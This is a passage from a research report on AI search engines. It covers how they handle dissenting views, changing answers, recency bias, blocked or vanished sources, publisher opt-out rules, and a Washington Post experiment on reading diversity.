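That 16% probably makes the lists look more divided than they are, because one differing label among ten is enough to exclude a page. If each result independently had an 83% chance of matching the prevailing label, all ten would match about 16% of the time (0.83¹⁰), and a typical page would have only one or two exceptions. A snippet that doesn't address the question also counts as mixed, so a page can be excluded even when none of its results contradict each other. The share of pages with both a yes and a no would be a better measure of visible disagreement.

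Grossman and colleagues found that 33.4% of AI Overviews for their 1,000 debate questions opened with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. The topics included the use of robots in the military, AI in medical diagnosis, limits on eating meat to reduce global warming, and immigration reform. An answer that opens with "yes" may still present the other side further down, so these figures don't measure how often answers leave out dissenting views. Google builds AI Overviews on a similar lightweight Gemini model, so the difference seems to result from how Google set up AI Overviews.

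### Answers that change sides

Kirsten and colleagues repeated their yes-or-no questions after five minutes and again after 24 hours. The table gives the share of questions whose label changed. Where an engine allowed it, they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero.

| Engine | Changed after 5 minutes | Changed after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, search optional | 9% | 10% |
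| Gemini | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-4o, always searches | 16% | 17% |
| AI Overviews | 17% | 16% |
| Perplexity Sonar | 27% | 28% |

At the default temperature, the five-minute figure doubled to 18% for the GPT-4o version that can skip the search and rose to 20% for Gemini. AI Overviews, whose temperature outsiders cannot set, changed on 17% of questions in one round of testing and 11% in another.

The rates barely rise between five minutes and a day, so new web pages can't be the main cause. Most of the changes must come from randomness in the searching and writing. When asked whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, the AI Overview correctly answered no. It answered yes five minutes later and again the next day.

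Some of these changes were only from yes to mixed, so the table overstates outright reversals. Even so, two people who ask the same question at about the same time can get opposite verdicts, with no sign that the matter is in doubt. Both positions still appear somewhere, but no single reader sees them together.

### The chance of meeting the other side

Suppose that two of ten results dissent from the other eight, and a reader opens three at random. The chance that all three belong to the majority is

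(8/10) × (7/9) × (6/8) = 336/720 ≈ 0.47

so the chance of opening at least one dissenting page is about 53%. It would be 20% for someone who opens one page and 78% for someone who opens five.

The reader's own effort matters much less with a written answer, because a reader who doesn't follow the links sees dissent only if the model mentions it. If the model does so more than 53% of the time, even someone who would have opened three pages from the list is more likely to see dissent in the answer. Between 20% and 53%, the answer helps someone who would have opened one page and hurts someone who would have opened three. The share of mixed answers in the yes-or-no test, 26%, falls in that range, but it is a rough guide at best. Some of the questions may have had no real dissent to mention, and some of the mixed answers merely avoided the question.

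Real readers favour the top results rather than choosing at random, and a dissenting page from a less established site will often rank lower, which reduces the chance below 53%. But readers also see titles and snippets without opening anything, so they can notice a dispute when one title contradicts the others.

### Variety and caution in the wording

Aral and colleagues compared the variety of meaning within an AI Overview and within a page of ordinary results. They split each AI Overview into sentences or bullet points, and each page of results into its snippets. They then turned every piece into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and averaged the distance between all pairs of pieces:

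variety = average over all pairs (j, k) of [1 − cos(eⱼ, eₖ)]

Here eⱼ is the embedding of piece j, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. AI Overviews had less variety than ordinary results in every subject category.

One reason could be that a single model writes an AI Overview, while ten authors write the ten snippets. To test this, the researchers ran a quarter of the material, both AI and ordinary, through the same paraphrasing software, which gave it all a similar style. The gap grew, and it also remained when they switched to a newer embedding model with a different design.

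These checks make writing style an unlikely explanation, but the metric still doesn't measure disagreement. "The tax raised employment" and "the tax did not raise employment" usually have similar embeddings because they share a subject and most of their words. A snippet about an unrelated meaning of the search term has an embedding far from both, so some of the variety in ordinary results may come from irrelevant pages.

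Another test suggests that AI answers lose breadth mainly on vague questions. For each query, Kirsten and colleagues had a language model list the concepts that appeared in any engine's output and counted how many each engine covered. Ordinary results covered 78% on average, and the AI engines 71% to 78%. The gap was wider for the queries on which the engines agreed least, such as "what is an example of inequality?". For those queries, ordinary results covered 67%, AI Overviews 55% and the GPT-4o version that can skip the search 48%.

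An answer can also hide doubt by leaving out words that express it. Huang and colleagues found that tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of the words that GPT-4o-mini wrote without web search, 1.5% of its words with search and 1.0% of the words in AI Overviews. They did not compare the answers with the cited pages, so these figures don't show whether AI answers remove caution that the sources expressed. It is also reasonable for a model to hedge less about a fact, such as a date, that it has just looked up.

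The 60% figure also compares an OpenAI model with a Google product, so it mixes the effect of searching with differences between the companies' systems. The 40% figure is better evidence because it compares one model with and without search. Words of certainty such as "always" and "never" became rarer too, falling from 1.0% to 0.7% with search and to 0.5% in AI Overviews. But tentative words fell by a larger proportion, so the ratio of certain to tentative words rose from 0.39 to 0.49 in both.

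### Critics who leave little trace

An engine may cite a critical page but use little of it, as AI Overviews do with social media and forum pages. On the same measure from Huang and colleagues, pages with a negative tone scored 13.8 percentage points below the average for their answers in AI Overviews and 3.7 points below in OpenAI's model, though the smaller gap could be due to chance. Highly opinionated pages scored two to three points below average in both systems.

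A page about a disease or a war will sound negative whatever its position, so a negative tone doesn't necessarily indicate dissent. The measure's bias towards long pages may also explain part of the shortfall for forum pages. The results are consistent with AI Overviews neglecting critics, but they don't establish it.

Better evidence comes from Reddit Answers, the forum's AI search, which writes answers using only users' posts and comments. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, sent it 10,000 questions three times each and collected 14.68 million comments from the discussions it retrieved. Readers vote comments up or down, and 5.1% of all the comments had a score of zero or less, compared with 0.53% of those Reddit Answers used. It was also about one sixth as likely to use comments that Reddit marks as controversial. The typical comment it used scored higher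 than 91% of the comments in its discussion.

Some of the excluded comments must be abuse or bad advice. Reddit also puts popular comments near the top, so a person who reads only the first few would miss much of the same material. When the researchers compared comments in the same discussion with similar scores and positions, controversial ones still had 26% lower odds of being selected, though that estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval 2% to 44% lower). Most of the loss thus comes from the engine favoring comments with more votes, and being disputed may further reduce a comment's chances. Even after adjusting for votes, formal comments were more likely to be used and personal accounts less likely, which puts dissenters whose evidence is their own experience at a disadvantage.

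### Asking for what one already believes

People can also miss dissent because they never ask about it. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, ran an early, often-cited experiment on this. They gave 115 Americans one of three topics: universal health care, federal funding for sanctuary cities (which limit their cooperation with immigration authorities), or student debt relief. Each person searched at least three times and then wrote a short essay. Some used a conventional list of results, some a GPT-4 chat system that wrote answers, and the rest the same chat system with references. For each topic, all three systems drew on the same 47 documents, of which 18 were in favour, 20 against and nine neutral.

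The share of people's queries that leaned towards their existing opinion exceeded the share that leaned against it by 1.5 percentage points with the list, 15.0 with the chat and 16.2 with the chat that gave references. Chat users also tended to write longer and more opinionated questions. Everyone then read two new articles, one on each side. Chat users agreed more with the article on their own side by 1.8 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 for list users. But the chat users' opinions moved no further than the list users' did, and their essays were no more one-sided.

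Counting only queries makes list users' reading look more balanced than it was, because they choose again when they click. They opened an average of 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that didn't, so 58% of those clicks went to their own side. Chat users spent 117 seconds reading answers that agreed with them and 79 seconds on answers that didn't, so 60% of that time went to their own side. Clicks and seconds are different units, but these figures give little reason to think that chat users read a much more one-sided selection.

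In a follow-up with 148 more people, Sharma and colleagues set some of the chat systems to agree or disagree with the user's opinion. When the system agreed, the lean in the queries rose to 42.9 points, compared with 15.6 for a neutral system. When it disagreed, the lean was 12.3, not significantly different from neutral, although the users' essays became somewhat more balanced. A chatbot that agrees with its user therefore seems to be a larger risk than the chat format itself.

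Later experiments have had mixed results. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, randomly assigned 194 people to a search engine or a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini. Each person researched one of four debates: bottled water, social media, vegetarianism or school uniforms. The researchers predicted, in a plan registered in advance, that chatbot users would learn fewer new arguments and reason less critically, but they found neither effect. Search users listed an average of 2.58 new arguments and scored 2.85 out of four for reasoning, while chatbot users listed 2.77 and scored 2.82. About two thirds of each group kept exactly the same opinion.

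The experiment had enough people to detect a moderate difference but could have missed a small one, and the topics were so familiar that participants may have had little left to learn. It also didn't record whether people's questions leaned towards their own opinions, so it did not retest the main finding from 2024. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) reports that chat led users of a live-events website to search across fewer categories. The evidence so far suggests that chat can change what people ask, but nobody has shown that a single session with a neutral system changes their opinions more than a list of search results does.

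### When dropping a view is a gain

Some minority views are wrong. If the two dissenting pages in the example above claim that the Earth is flat, the 53% is the chance of opening a misleading page, and an answer that leaves them out helps the reader. A list can also create false balance by giving a fringe claim and a well-established finding one entry each. Lists can favor one side too, and *From SERPs to Sound* (2026) cites earlier research in which people's attitudes shifted after they saw results that over-represented one viewpoint.

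This defence of AI answers works only if the engine can distinguish a mistaken minority from a correct one, and the evidence for that is weak. The AI Overview about the Jake Paul fight kept the mistaken minority view, and the answers about Soria went from right to wrong in five minutes. Siding with the majority isn't reliable either. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) points out that a majority vote fails when misleading sources outnumber reliable ones. When a fact changes, the pages with the new information are usually in the minority at first.

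The defence also applies to only some kinds of disagreement. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) uses a language model to sort search results into five groups: no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions or research outcomes, outdated information, and false or misleading information. Dropping a view is easiest to justify when it is false or misleading. In a conflict of opinion, such as whether to reform immigration laws, leaving out one side amounts to taking the other side. When information is outdated, the reader mostly needs to know its date.

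Even when a minority view is wrong, it is better for the engine to report it with its standing than to omit it. For example, the engine can report that health agencies recommend a vaccine and that the few studies suggesting otherwise have known flaws. A bare list of links can't provide that context, which shows readers who have met the mistaken claim elsewhere what is wrong with it. The false-balance objection therefore justifies giving mistaken views less space and labeling them, but not leaving them out.

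### Labels for contested claims

Aral and colleagues propose that platforms add badges to contested claims, show how confident the system is in each statement, link every important claim to the passage that supports it, and note when reputable sources disagree. They cite an experiment in which such signals reduced people's over-reliance on AI answers without slowing them down. Unless a badge links to the opposing source, however, readers learn only that someone disagrees.

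*EvoTrustRAG* (2026) instructs the model to give the competing values when the retrieved evidence is unresolved, rather than silently pick one side. If the evidence changed over time, the model must keep both the old and new states and mark which is current. A separate program then rejects any answer that takes a side without listing the identifier of the unresolved conflict. The program confirms that the model declared the conflict in its output, but not that the sentence the reader sees describes both sides fairly.

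Merely asking a model to be balanced achieves little. Liu and colleagues gave models 100 contested questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, along with conflicting passages from Google. They split each answer into single claims and checked each claim against every passage. They counted a claim as conflicted if at least one passage supported it and at least one contradicted it. If a claim acknowledged the disagreement, passages on both sides counted as support, so answers that did this had fewer conflicted claims. With ordinary instructions, 51.3% of the claims from GPT-5.4 mini were conflicted. Two sets of instructions that asked for balance lowered this only to 50.4% and 50.2%. For the open model Qwen3-32B, one set lowered the share from 53.9% to 52.0% and the other raised it to 55.8%.

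Detecting conflicts with software is easier than getting models to mention them. Liu and colleagues' method detected 90% of the conflicts in 2,293 test cases, and 98% of the conflicts it reported were real. But many of those cases contained planted contradictions. On real web pages about matters of opinion, the method wrongly flagged about one in six claims that had no conflict. Badges with that error rate would appear on many undisputed statements, and readers might learn to ignore them.

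A label should also convey how lopsided a dispute is. Liu and colleagues divide the number of contradicting documents by the number that either support or contradict the claim. For the example with eight results on one side and two on the other, the ratio is 0.2, while an even split gives 0.5. This helps avoid false balance, but it counts documents rather than evidence, so ten sites that copy one press release count ten times as much as a careful study that nobody copied.

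Giving more weight to reputable sources would partly fix this. *From Evidence to Judgment* does so by telling its model to cite government sites, journals and major news outlets first and to treat blogs and forums as low in credibility. But that rule treats a specialist's blog the same as a crank's. The rating services have no scores for most obscure sites, so an engine that marks disagreement only among reputable sources would still leave out dissent from those sites.

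## Old pages and blocked sites: what never reaches the answer

When an AI answer engine leaves out a dissenting page, it has often read the page first. It never reads many other pages, even ones that match the question well. Some are outranked by newer pages, some no longer exist, and some are on sites that don't let AI engines use their content.

### Newer pages in AI answers

Answer engines cite newer pages than Google's ordinary results do, at least on questions about what to buy. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 100 ranking questions about consumer electronics and 100 about cars to Google and to three AI models with web search. They collected up to ten pages per question and read each page's date from its code or text.

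| | Median age, electronics | Share of pages with a date | Median age, cars | Share of pages with a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62 days | 93% | 148 days | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 80 days | 93% | 162 days | 73% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 90 days | 63% | 217 days | 43% |
| Google | 130 days | 62% | 493 days | 44% |

More than half of Google's car pages had no readable date, so their median age could be misleading if the undated pages are older or newer than the rest. The safest comparison is with Perplexity, because the researchers could date almost the same share of its pages as of Google's. The median age of Google's pages was still 1.4 times Perplexity's for electronics and 2.3 times for cars.

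Part of the gap may come from the kinds of sites each engine cites. On a separate set of 300 electronics questions, social media and forum pages made up 34% of Google's sources and 1% of Claude's, while independent media made up 41% of Google's and 65% of Claude's. Magazines reissue their buying guides every season, but a forum thread usually keeps its original date. An engine that cited magazines instead of forums would therefore cite pages with newer dates, even if it didn't select pages by date.

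Chinese answer engines also cite a lot of recent material. Among the cited pages that Zhen and colleagues could date, 32% were less than 30 days old, rising to 61% for highly time-sensitive questions. A page's age had almost no correlation (0.04) with its position in the answer, so age seems to affect which pages the engines select but hardly affects their order.

### What a date does to a ranking

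These comparisons can't show whether a model responds to the date itself. To test that, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, changed only the dates on the texts. They studied reranking, in which a language model reorders the candidates that a faster search has found.

Seven models each ranked 100 passages for each of 129 test queries. The researchers then put an invented publication date in front of every passage. The passage the model had ranked first got 1 January 1926, the second got 1927, and so on up to 2025 for the last. Each model then ranked the passages again. The order would stay the same if dates had no effect, and would reverse if the models ranked only by date, newest first.

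All seven models reordered the passages. The average passage moved 1.8 places with GPT-4o on one set of queries and 5.3 places with the small Llama 3 8B on the other, and one passage moved 95 places. The top ten passages became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer on average. Completely reversing the order would have made them 90 years newer, so the models mostly kept their original relevance rankings.

Even this modest shift probably overstates the preference for new dates. The top ten passages start with the ten oldest dates, so any reshuffling, even a random one, makes them newer. The passages in places 11 to 20 also became newer with every model, but a random shuffle would tend to do the same, since 80 passages lie below them and only ten above. A control run with the newest dates at the top would separate a preference for new dates from the effect of reshuffling, but Fang and colleagues report none.

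They also gave four open models pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. After a model had picked one, they dated its choice 1980 and the other passage 2025, and asked again. Llama 3 8B switched its choice on 25% of pairs and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B on 9%. Few real searches involve a 45-year gap, and a model may also switch between equally good passages merely because the text has changed.

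The models date from 2023 and 2024, and larger ones were generally steadier than smaller ones from the same company, so today's may well be steadier. But even a small preference for recent dates rewards sites that keep changing theirs. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that most updates to web pages are minor, and even correcting a typo can reset a page's date. A magazine can do that every month, while a page whose author has died or lost interest keeps its old date even if it is still accurate.

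### When the newest page is the right one

Readers need the most recent information on many questions, such as prices, opening hours or who holds an office. Outdated information caused GPT-4o's mistake about Ricky Hatton's death, and a 493-day-old buying guide may recommend cars that dealers no longer sell.

Legal questions are harder because the right version of the law depends on when the events took place. A dispute over a 2015 tax return, for example, may depend on the law of that year. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested language models on questions about statutes. Web search improved many answers, but where the law had since been amended, models with search did substantially better on recent cases than on older ones. This would be expected if search returned the current statute regardless of the year in question. The evidence that the models themselves favour recent law was mixed.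 The paper recommends searching a curated collection that holds every version of a statute and filtering it by date.

A search system can also classify a query before deciding how much a source's age should matter. *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci* (2026) describes a system for scientific papers that uses simple rules to label each query as current, survey-like or foundational. It weighs recency differently for each label, using a half-life, the time in which a paper's freshness score falls by half. With a half-life of one year, a ten-year-old paper would keep about a thousandth of its freshness score (0.5¹⁰), so applying that setting to every query would push classic papers far down the rankings. The idea is sensible but hard to tune. Some versions made the rankings much worse, which the paper attributes to poor calibration.

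Old pages still appear in Google's AI features. In *Google has revealed its AI click data*, Wilson-Beales (2026) took the pages that drew the most AI clicks on two publishers' sites and sorted them by publication date. Older articles brought in a useful share of those clicks on both sites. Recent articles got more clicks per appearance, but this was also true in ordinary search.

### Pages that no longer exist

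For *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), Pew Research Center sampled almost a million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and checked in October 2023 whether they still worked. A quarter of the pages that had existed at some point between 2013 and 2023 were gone. The share was 38% for pages from 2013 and 8% for pages from 2023. Pew checked only whether pages loaded, so a page whose owner had replaced all of its text did not count as gone.

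Conventional search engines also drop dead pages, but a model may have learned from a page before it disappeared and may still repeat its content, with no page left to cite. Pew also found that 54% of Wikipedia articles had at least one dead link among their references. In several of the audits above, answer engines cite Wikipedia more than any other site, so a reader who follows a citation there may find that the link to the article's own source is dead.

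The main remedy is the Internet Archive, a non-profit library whose Wayback Machine has saved copies of web pages since the 1990s. Some sites have begun to shut it out because AI companies can collect their text from the saved copies. Reddit announced in August 2025 that it would limit the Archive to Reddit's home page, after finding that AI companies had taken posts from the Wayback Machine. Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, reported in January 2026 that the New York Times was blocking the Archive's crawlers and that the Guardian was limiting access to its articles there. If a site blocks the Archive and later closes, there may be no public copy of its pages for readers or answer engines to find.

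### How a website refuses

The oldest way for a site to refuse crawlers (programs that fetch web pages) is robots.txt, a text file in which the site lists the crawlers it doesn't want and the pages they should not fetch. Compliance is voluntary, and the file can't block crawlers that ignore it.

A site that blocks Google's main crawler loses its place in ordinary search, which few sites can accept. Google therefore added a separate name, Google-Extended, that sites can block in robots.txt. Danielle Romain presented it in *An update on web publisher controls* as a way to choose whether a site's content helps to improve Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini. Blocking Google-Extended also keeps a site's pages out of the searches that Gemini runs to write its answers, but not out of AI Overviews, which Google treats as part of search.

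Until 2026, a site could leave AI Overviews only by giving up something in ordinary search as well. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google’s AI Search Features Means Now* (2026) sets out what each control does:

| Control | Effect |
|---|---|
| "Noindex" tag | Removes a page from Google Search altogether |
| "Nosnippet" tag | Keeps a page out of AI Overviews, but also removes its text preview from ordinary results |
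| Google-Extended | Keeps content out of Gemini's training and the Gemini app's answers, but not out of AI Overviews |
| Search generative AI control (2026) | Keeps a site out of Google's AI search features and leaves its ordinary results and AI training as they were |

### Twenty-one publishers missing from Gemini

Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never cited 21 well-known publishers, although Google's ordinary results and AI Overviews each used every one of them for at least 20 queries. The publishers include the New York Times, the BBC, CNN, Reuters, Nature, Wiley, Scientific American and Consumer Reports. All 21 block Google-Extended, so Gemini left them out at their own request.

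Sites that block Google-Extended were also cited less in AI Overviews than in ordinary search, even though Google could still use their pages in the overviews. The difference remained when the researchers compared sources for the same query and controlled for each site's popularity and subject. This was unexpected, because Google says blocking Google-Extended does not affect a site's inclusion in search.

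Grossman and colleagues don't identify the cause. One possibility is the model's memory. Search Engine Journal reports that Google-Extended also covers the training of models that write Google's AI search answers, and that ChatGPT was more likely to cite websites its model had named from memory. A model trained on less of a newspaper's text might name it less often. Paywalls are another possibility, since they are common among news and journal publishers and may leave an engine with little text to use. A deliberate penalty fits less well with the researchers' data on American politicians, where AI Overviews cited the New York Times more often than ordinary search did.

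### The dispute over opting out

Publishers want to opt out of AI answers mainly because they believe the answers reduce visits to their sites, but leaving search altogether would reduce visits far more. In Britain, where Google handles more than 90% of general searches, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave the company "strategic market status" in October 2025, which allows the regulator to set rules for it. The CMA proposed an opt-out in January 2026. Google responded in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* that it was exploring such a control, and warned against any change that would leave users with a fragmented or confusing search page.

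The CMA imposed its rules on 3 June 2026. Google must let publishers keep their content out of AI features in search and out of the fine-tuning of AI models (further training on selected material). It must also credit content with clear links. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to give publishers detailed figures on how users engage with their content in AI features. Google has nine months to comply in full and must publish a compliance report every six months for the first year.

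Google began testing its control with some British sites the same week. When a site owner switches it on, the site disappears from AI Overviews, from AI Mode (Google's conversational search) and from the AI features in Discover, its mobile news feed. Google promises in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* (2026) that it will not use the choice as a ranking signal elsewhere in search. It extended the control to sites worldwide in August.

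An owner can apply the opt-out to a whole site, or to a part, such as a blog, that they have registered separately with Google. Google told the CMA that page-level controls were feasible but would take the full nine months, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights* (2026). Until then, a newspaper can't easily withhold one costly investigation while leaving the rest of its news in AI answers.

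Publishers had a practical reason to hesitate before opting out of Google's AI search features. Southern (2026), in *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out*, pointed out that the control arrived without the click data they needed to decide whether to use it. Google's early reports showed how often AI features displayed a site, but not how many people clicked.

News sites also feared losing their place in Top Stories, the row of headlines that Google shows for current events. NewzDash, which sells news-tracking data, found that this row now appears inside an AI Overview in 15.5% of the American results with Top Stories that it tracked. In those cases, the usual row was missing from the rest of the page. NewzDash's founder, John Shehata, thinks a publisher that opts out will probably lose those headlines too. Google has not confirmed this, and NewzDash did not publish its sample sizes.

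Spencer Cohen of Oxford and Todd Davies of University College London doubt that the opt-out would help publishers even if it worked perfectly. In a paper described by Search Engine Journal, they argue that it neither protects publishers' business models nor gives them a meaningful choice. The way the results page works supports their argument. When one newspaper opts out, the AI Overview still appears above the ordinary results, and Google can write it from competitors' articles. A newspaper that opts out alone therefore loses its link, but the answer remains. Opting out could help only if enough publishers did it together to make the answers noticeably worse.

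The European Commission also sent publishers a questionnaire, with replies due by 28 August 2026, asking whether they planned to use Google's AI search opt-out and which commercial factors affected the decision (The News International, *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out*, 2026). The replies may decide whether the Commission accepts the opt-out as sufficient (Stanciuc, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*, 2026). In October, five French publishers' groups added evidence from the 22 July launch of AI Overviews in France (Rijo, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, 2026). Google could face a fine of up to 10% of its global annual revenue.

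Turkey has gone further for news publishers. An interim order of 8 October lets them leave AI Overviews while staying in search, and grants them non-discrimination and "value-based" terms, according to Rijo's *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* (2026).

### A site that left for 28 days

Cyrus Shepard, who writes a newsletter about search marketing, opted his own site out of Google's AI answers. *We Opted Out of Google AI Search* (Shepard, 2026) reports that the site disappeared from them within an hour. It had been appearing there 500 to 1,000 times a day, about 10% of all its appearances in Google. It kept its first place in the ordinary results for the search he shows as an example. After 28 days he opted back in, and the site returned to the AI answers almost as quickly.

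Google did not yet report AI clicks separately, so Shepard estimated them by comparing the site's total clicks when it was in the AI features with its total when it was not. He concluded that people clicked on 0.9% of its appearances in AI answers, compared with about 0.4% of its appearances in Google overall. He also concluded that AI features had brought in about 21% of its Google clicks. Ordinary links seemed to get about 2% more clicks when the site appeared in the AI answer above them.

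The figures are consistent, since 10% of appearances at a click rate of 0.9% comes to about 22% of the clicks from all appearances at 0.4%. But Shepard gives a range of 0.7% to 1.1% for the 0.9% rate, which would put the share between about 18% and 28%. The figures also imply only 20 to 40 clicks a day from Google, including five to nine from AI answers, so a few slow weeks could change the result a good deal. Shepard warns against applying it to other sites and says he had worked to win AI citations for this one.

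His experiment shows what a site loses by leaving while all other sites stay, but it can't show how many visitors the site would have if AI Overviews did not exist.

Since 1 December 2026, publishers have been able to see their clicks and click rates from Google's AI features in Search Console, its free tool for site owners (Southern, 2026, *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*). Google says that half of the sites that appear daily in its AI search features get a higher click rate there than in search overall. Wilson-Beales found a lower click rate in AI features for most of the sites he checked, though he says they aren't a fair sample of the web. He also points out that the AI clicks in the new report are the traffic at risk, but a site may lose less than that because some of those readers would arrive through an ordinary result instead.

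### Which sources remain

Nobody has yet published a count of the sites that use Google's new control, so Gemini is the best evidence of what happens when many well-known publishers opt out at once. Its answers leave out news agencies, scientific journals and a leading tester of consumer products, which makes room for lesser-known sites.

The replacements may be less reliable. In the test on American politicians described earlier, sources with weak credibility ratings were only slightly more common in AI Overviews than in ordinary results, but clearly more common in Gemini, the product that omits blocking sites entirely. Gemini and AI Overviews differ in other ways too, so the difference can't all be attributed to blocking, but it is what we would expect if weaker sites replaced reputable publishers that opted out.

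Opting out also doesn't necessarily keep a page's content out of AI answers. If another site rewrites a newspaper's investigation, an AI Overview can still use the rewrite and link to that site instead of the newspaper. Sites that gain from a mention even when nobody clicks, such as companies with something to sell, have the most reason to stay. If many sites opted out, AI answers could therefore cite as many domains as before but draw on less independent reporting.

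Grossman and colleagues want AI companies to pay for content through negotiated licences, a fee each time a crawler fetches a page, or a share of revenue. Payment would give reputable publishers a reason to let crawlers back in. Negotiated licences would suit the BBC or Nature better than a local historian, because AI companies are unlikely to notice that the historian's site is missing. A standard fee per fetched page could reach small sites too, but it would pay them very little unless engines fetched their pages often.

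## Chance discovery: the Washington Post experiment

People learn from what they come across while looking for an answer, so readers could lose something to AI answers even if the engines chose their sources perfectly. The best evidence on this is a randomised experiment with 37,561 readers in the Washington Post's search box, and it goes against the fear that AI answers narrow what people read. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that, by its measures, readers who got AI answers covered more topics than readers who got only a list of articles, gave more attention to less popular topics, and had more topics in common with each other. "Filter bubble" is Eli Pariser's 2011 name for the way algorithms might close people off from unfamiliar information.

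### Two versions of one search page

From 1 October to 7 November 2024, the Post assigned readers to one of two groups the first time they searched its site. One group of 26,639 readers saw the usual ranked list of Post articles, and the other group of 10,922 saw the same list below an AI answer that cited up to five articles. Both groups searched the same archive, so any difference in what they read had to come from the results page.

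The Post launched the feature to the public as Ask The Post AI when the experiment ended. The public version shows no answer if it finds too little relevant reporting, according to infoDOCKET's *The Washington Post Launches “Ask The Post AI”* (2024). It uses only articles published since 2016, according to Gizmodo's *Jeff Bezos's Washington Post Launches an AI Product After Losing 250K Subscribers*.

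The Post designed the experiment and has a commercial interest in the result. Its technology arm, Arc XP, now sells other publishers a tool that answers questions from their own articles, which it announced in *Publishers Are Losing Their Readers to AI* (2026). But Lee and colleagues did the analysis themselves, and their agreement lets the Post check drafts only for proprietary information.

The random assignment was imperfect. The Post did not disclose its assignment code, and the share of readers who got AI answers varied from day to day. The groups also differed slightly before anyone had searched. For example, 64% of the ordinary group and 60% of the AI group had entered the site through the home page. Lee and colleagues compared readers who first searched on the same day, and adjusting for twelve characteristics in a separate check barely changed the results. Flaws of this size can't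 explain the large effects, but they are a reason for caution about the small ones. The researchers also did not register their comparisons in advance.

### How the experiment counted reading

Lee and colleagues used topic-modelling software to sort 370,654 Post articles into 62 topics. They dropped four, including daily weather forecasts, and kept 58, ranging from US national politics to golf. An article can belong to several topics, so opening one that is 60% about politics and 40% about economics adds 0.6 to the reader's politics total and 0.4 to their economics total.

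Each time the page displayed an AI answer, the researchers added one unit to the reader's total, the same as for an article, whether or not the reader looked at the answer. They worked out the answer's topics by averaging the topics of the articles it cited.

"Shared information" means reading about the 14 topics that reached the most people in the ordinary group. These topics include abortion, immigration, Israel and Palestine, food and the Catholic Church.

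To measure variety, the researchers calculated an effective number of topics. It has the same purpose as the effective number defined earlier, but a different formula. If pₖ is the share of reading that goes to topic k, then

effective number = exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ)

Someone who reads equally about four topics scores 4 on both versions. If 70% of their reading is about one topic and 10% is about each of the other three, they score 2.6 on this version and 1.9 on the earlier one, because this version gives more weight to topics they read little about.

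### More in common and more variety

The last column of the table covers the same readers as the middle one, but counts only the articles they opened, not the AI answers.

| | Ordinary results | With AI answers | With AI answers, opened articles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reading per reader (units) | 1.36 | 2.48 | 1.44 |
| Shared information per reader (units) | 0.68 | 1.14 | 0.69 |
| Readers reached by a shared topic | 36.9% | 55.4% | 35.1% |
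| Effective number of topics per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 | 4.61 |
| Effective number of topics, whole audience | 44.4 | 46.4 | 45.3 |
| Share of the ten most popular topics, whole audience | 41.1% | 36.7% | 38.2% |

Shared information rose by 69%, even as readers spread their reading over more topics. Both were possible because total reading rose by 82%. Reading on the other 44 topics rose by 95%, so the 14 shared topics fell from about 50% of all reading to 46%.

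Readers with AI answers searched 29% more often, 2.26 times each compared with 1.75 for readers without them. They opened 18% fewer articles per search but 6% more in total, because they searched more. The share of searches that led straight to another search rose from 10.4% to 21.6%. About 21% of searches ended the visit in both groups, so the answers did not make readers leave sooner.

The 38 days included a US presidential election, when political reading was presumably unusual. Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis without political topics, using three definitions of "political". The gains in variety remained, and the share of the ten most popular topics still fell, by 3.5 to 3.9 points instead of 4.4.

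### The gain that disappears

When only opened articles count, the effective number of topics per reader is 4.61 with AI answers and 4.58 without. The difference is not statistically significant, and its confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.10 to a gain of 0.16, so a gain in opened articles near the headline figure of 0.97 is very unlikely. Nearly all of the extra variety per reader comes from the answers.

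Whether that variety is real depends on whether a displayed answer should count as much as an article. By a rough calculation from the paper's totals, an opened article had about 1,200 words and an answer fewer than 100. The AI group's total was 82% higher than the ordinary group's in units, but only 14% higher in words. People seem to have read the answers, since the time they spent on search pages rose from 60 to 74 seconds per search. But a hundred-word answer doesn't inform people as much as an article does.

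Averaging the cited articles also makes an answer look broad. Suppose one reader opens two articles, each about a single topic, and so has an effective number of 2. Another reader who opens one article and sees one answer citing five articles on five further topics scores 4.5, even if the answer took only one sentence from each source. Real citations for one question overlap more than that, but any overlap short of total gives the answer an advantage. To check that the gain did not come only from quantity, Lee and colleagues compared two randomly chosen items per reader. The AI group still scored 4.67 against 3.71, but this comparison also counted an answer that blends five articles as one item.

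In the researchers' other checks, the gain per reader stayed positive, but its size varied widely. Counting each answer as half an article cut the gain from 0.97 to 0.61. Refitting the topic model with 72 topics gave a gain of 0.32. When the researchers estimated an answer's topics from its own text, the gain rose to 4.22, probably because the software spreads short texts over many topics.

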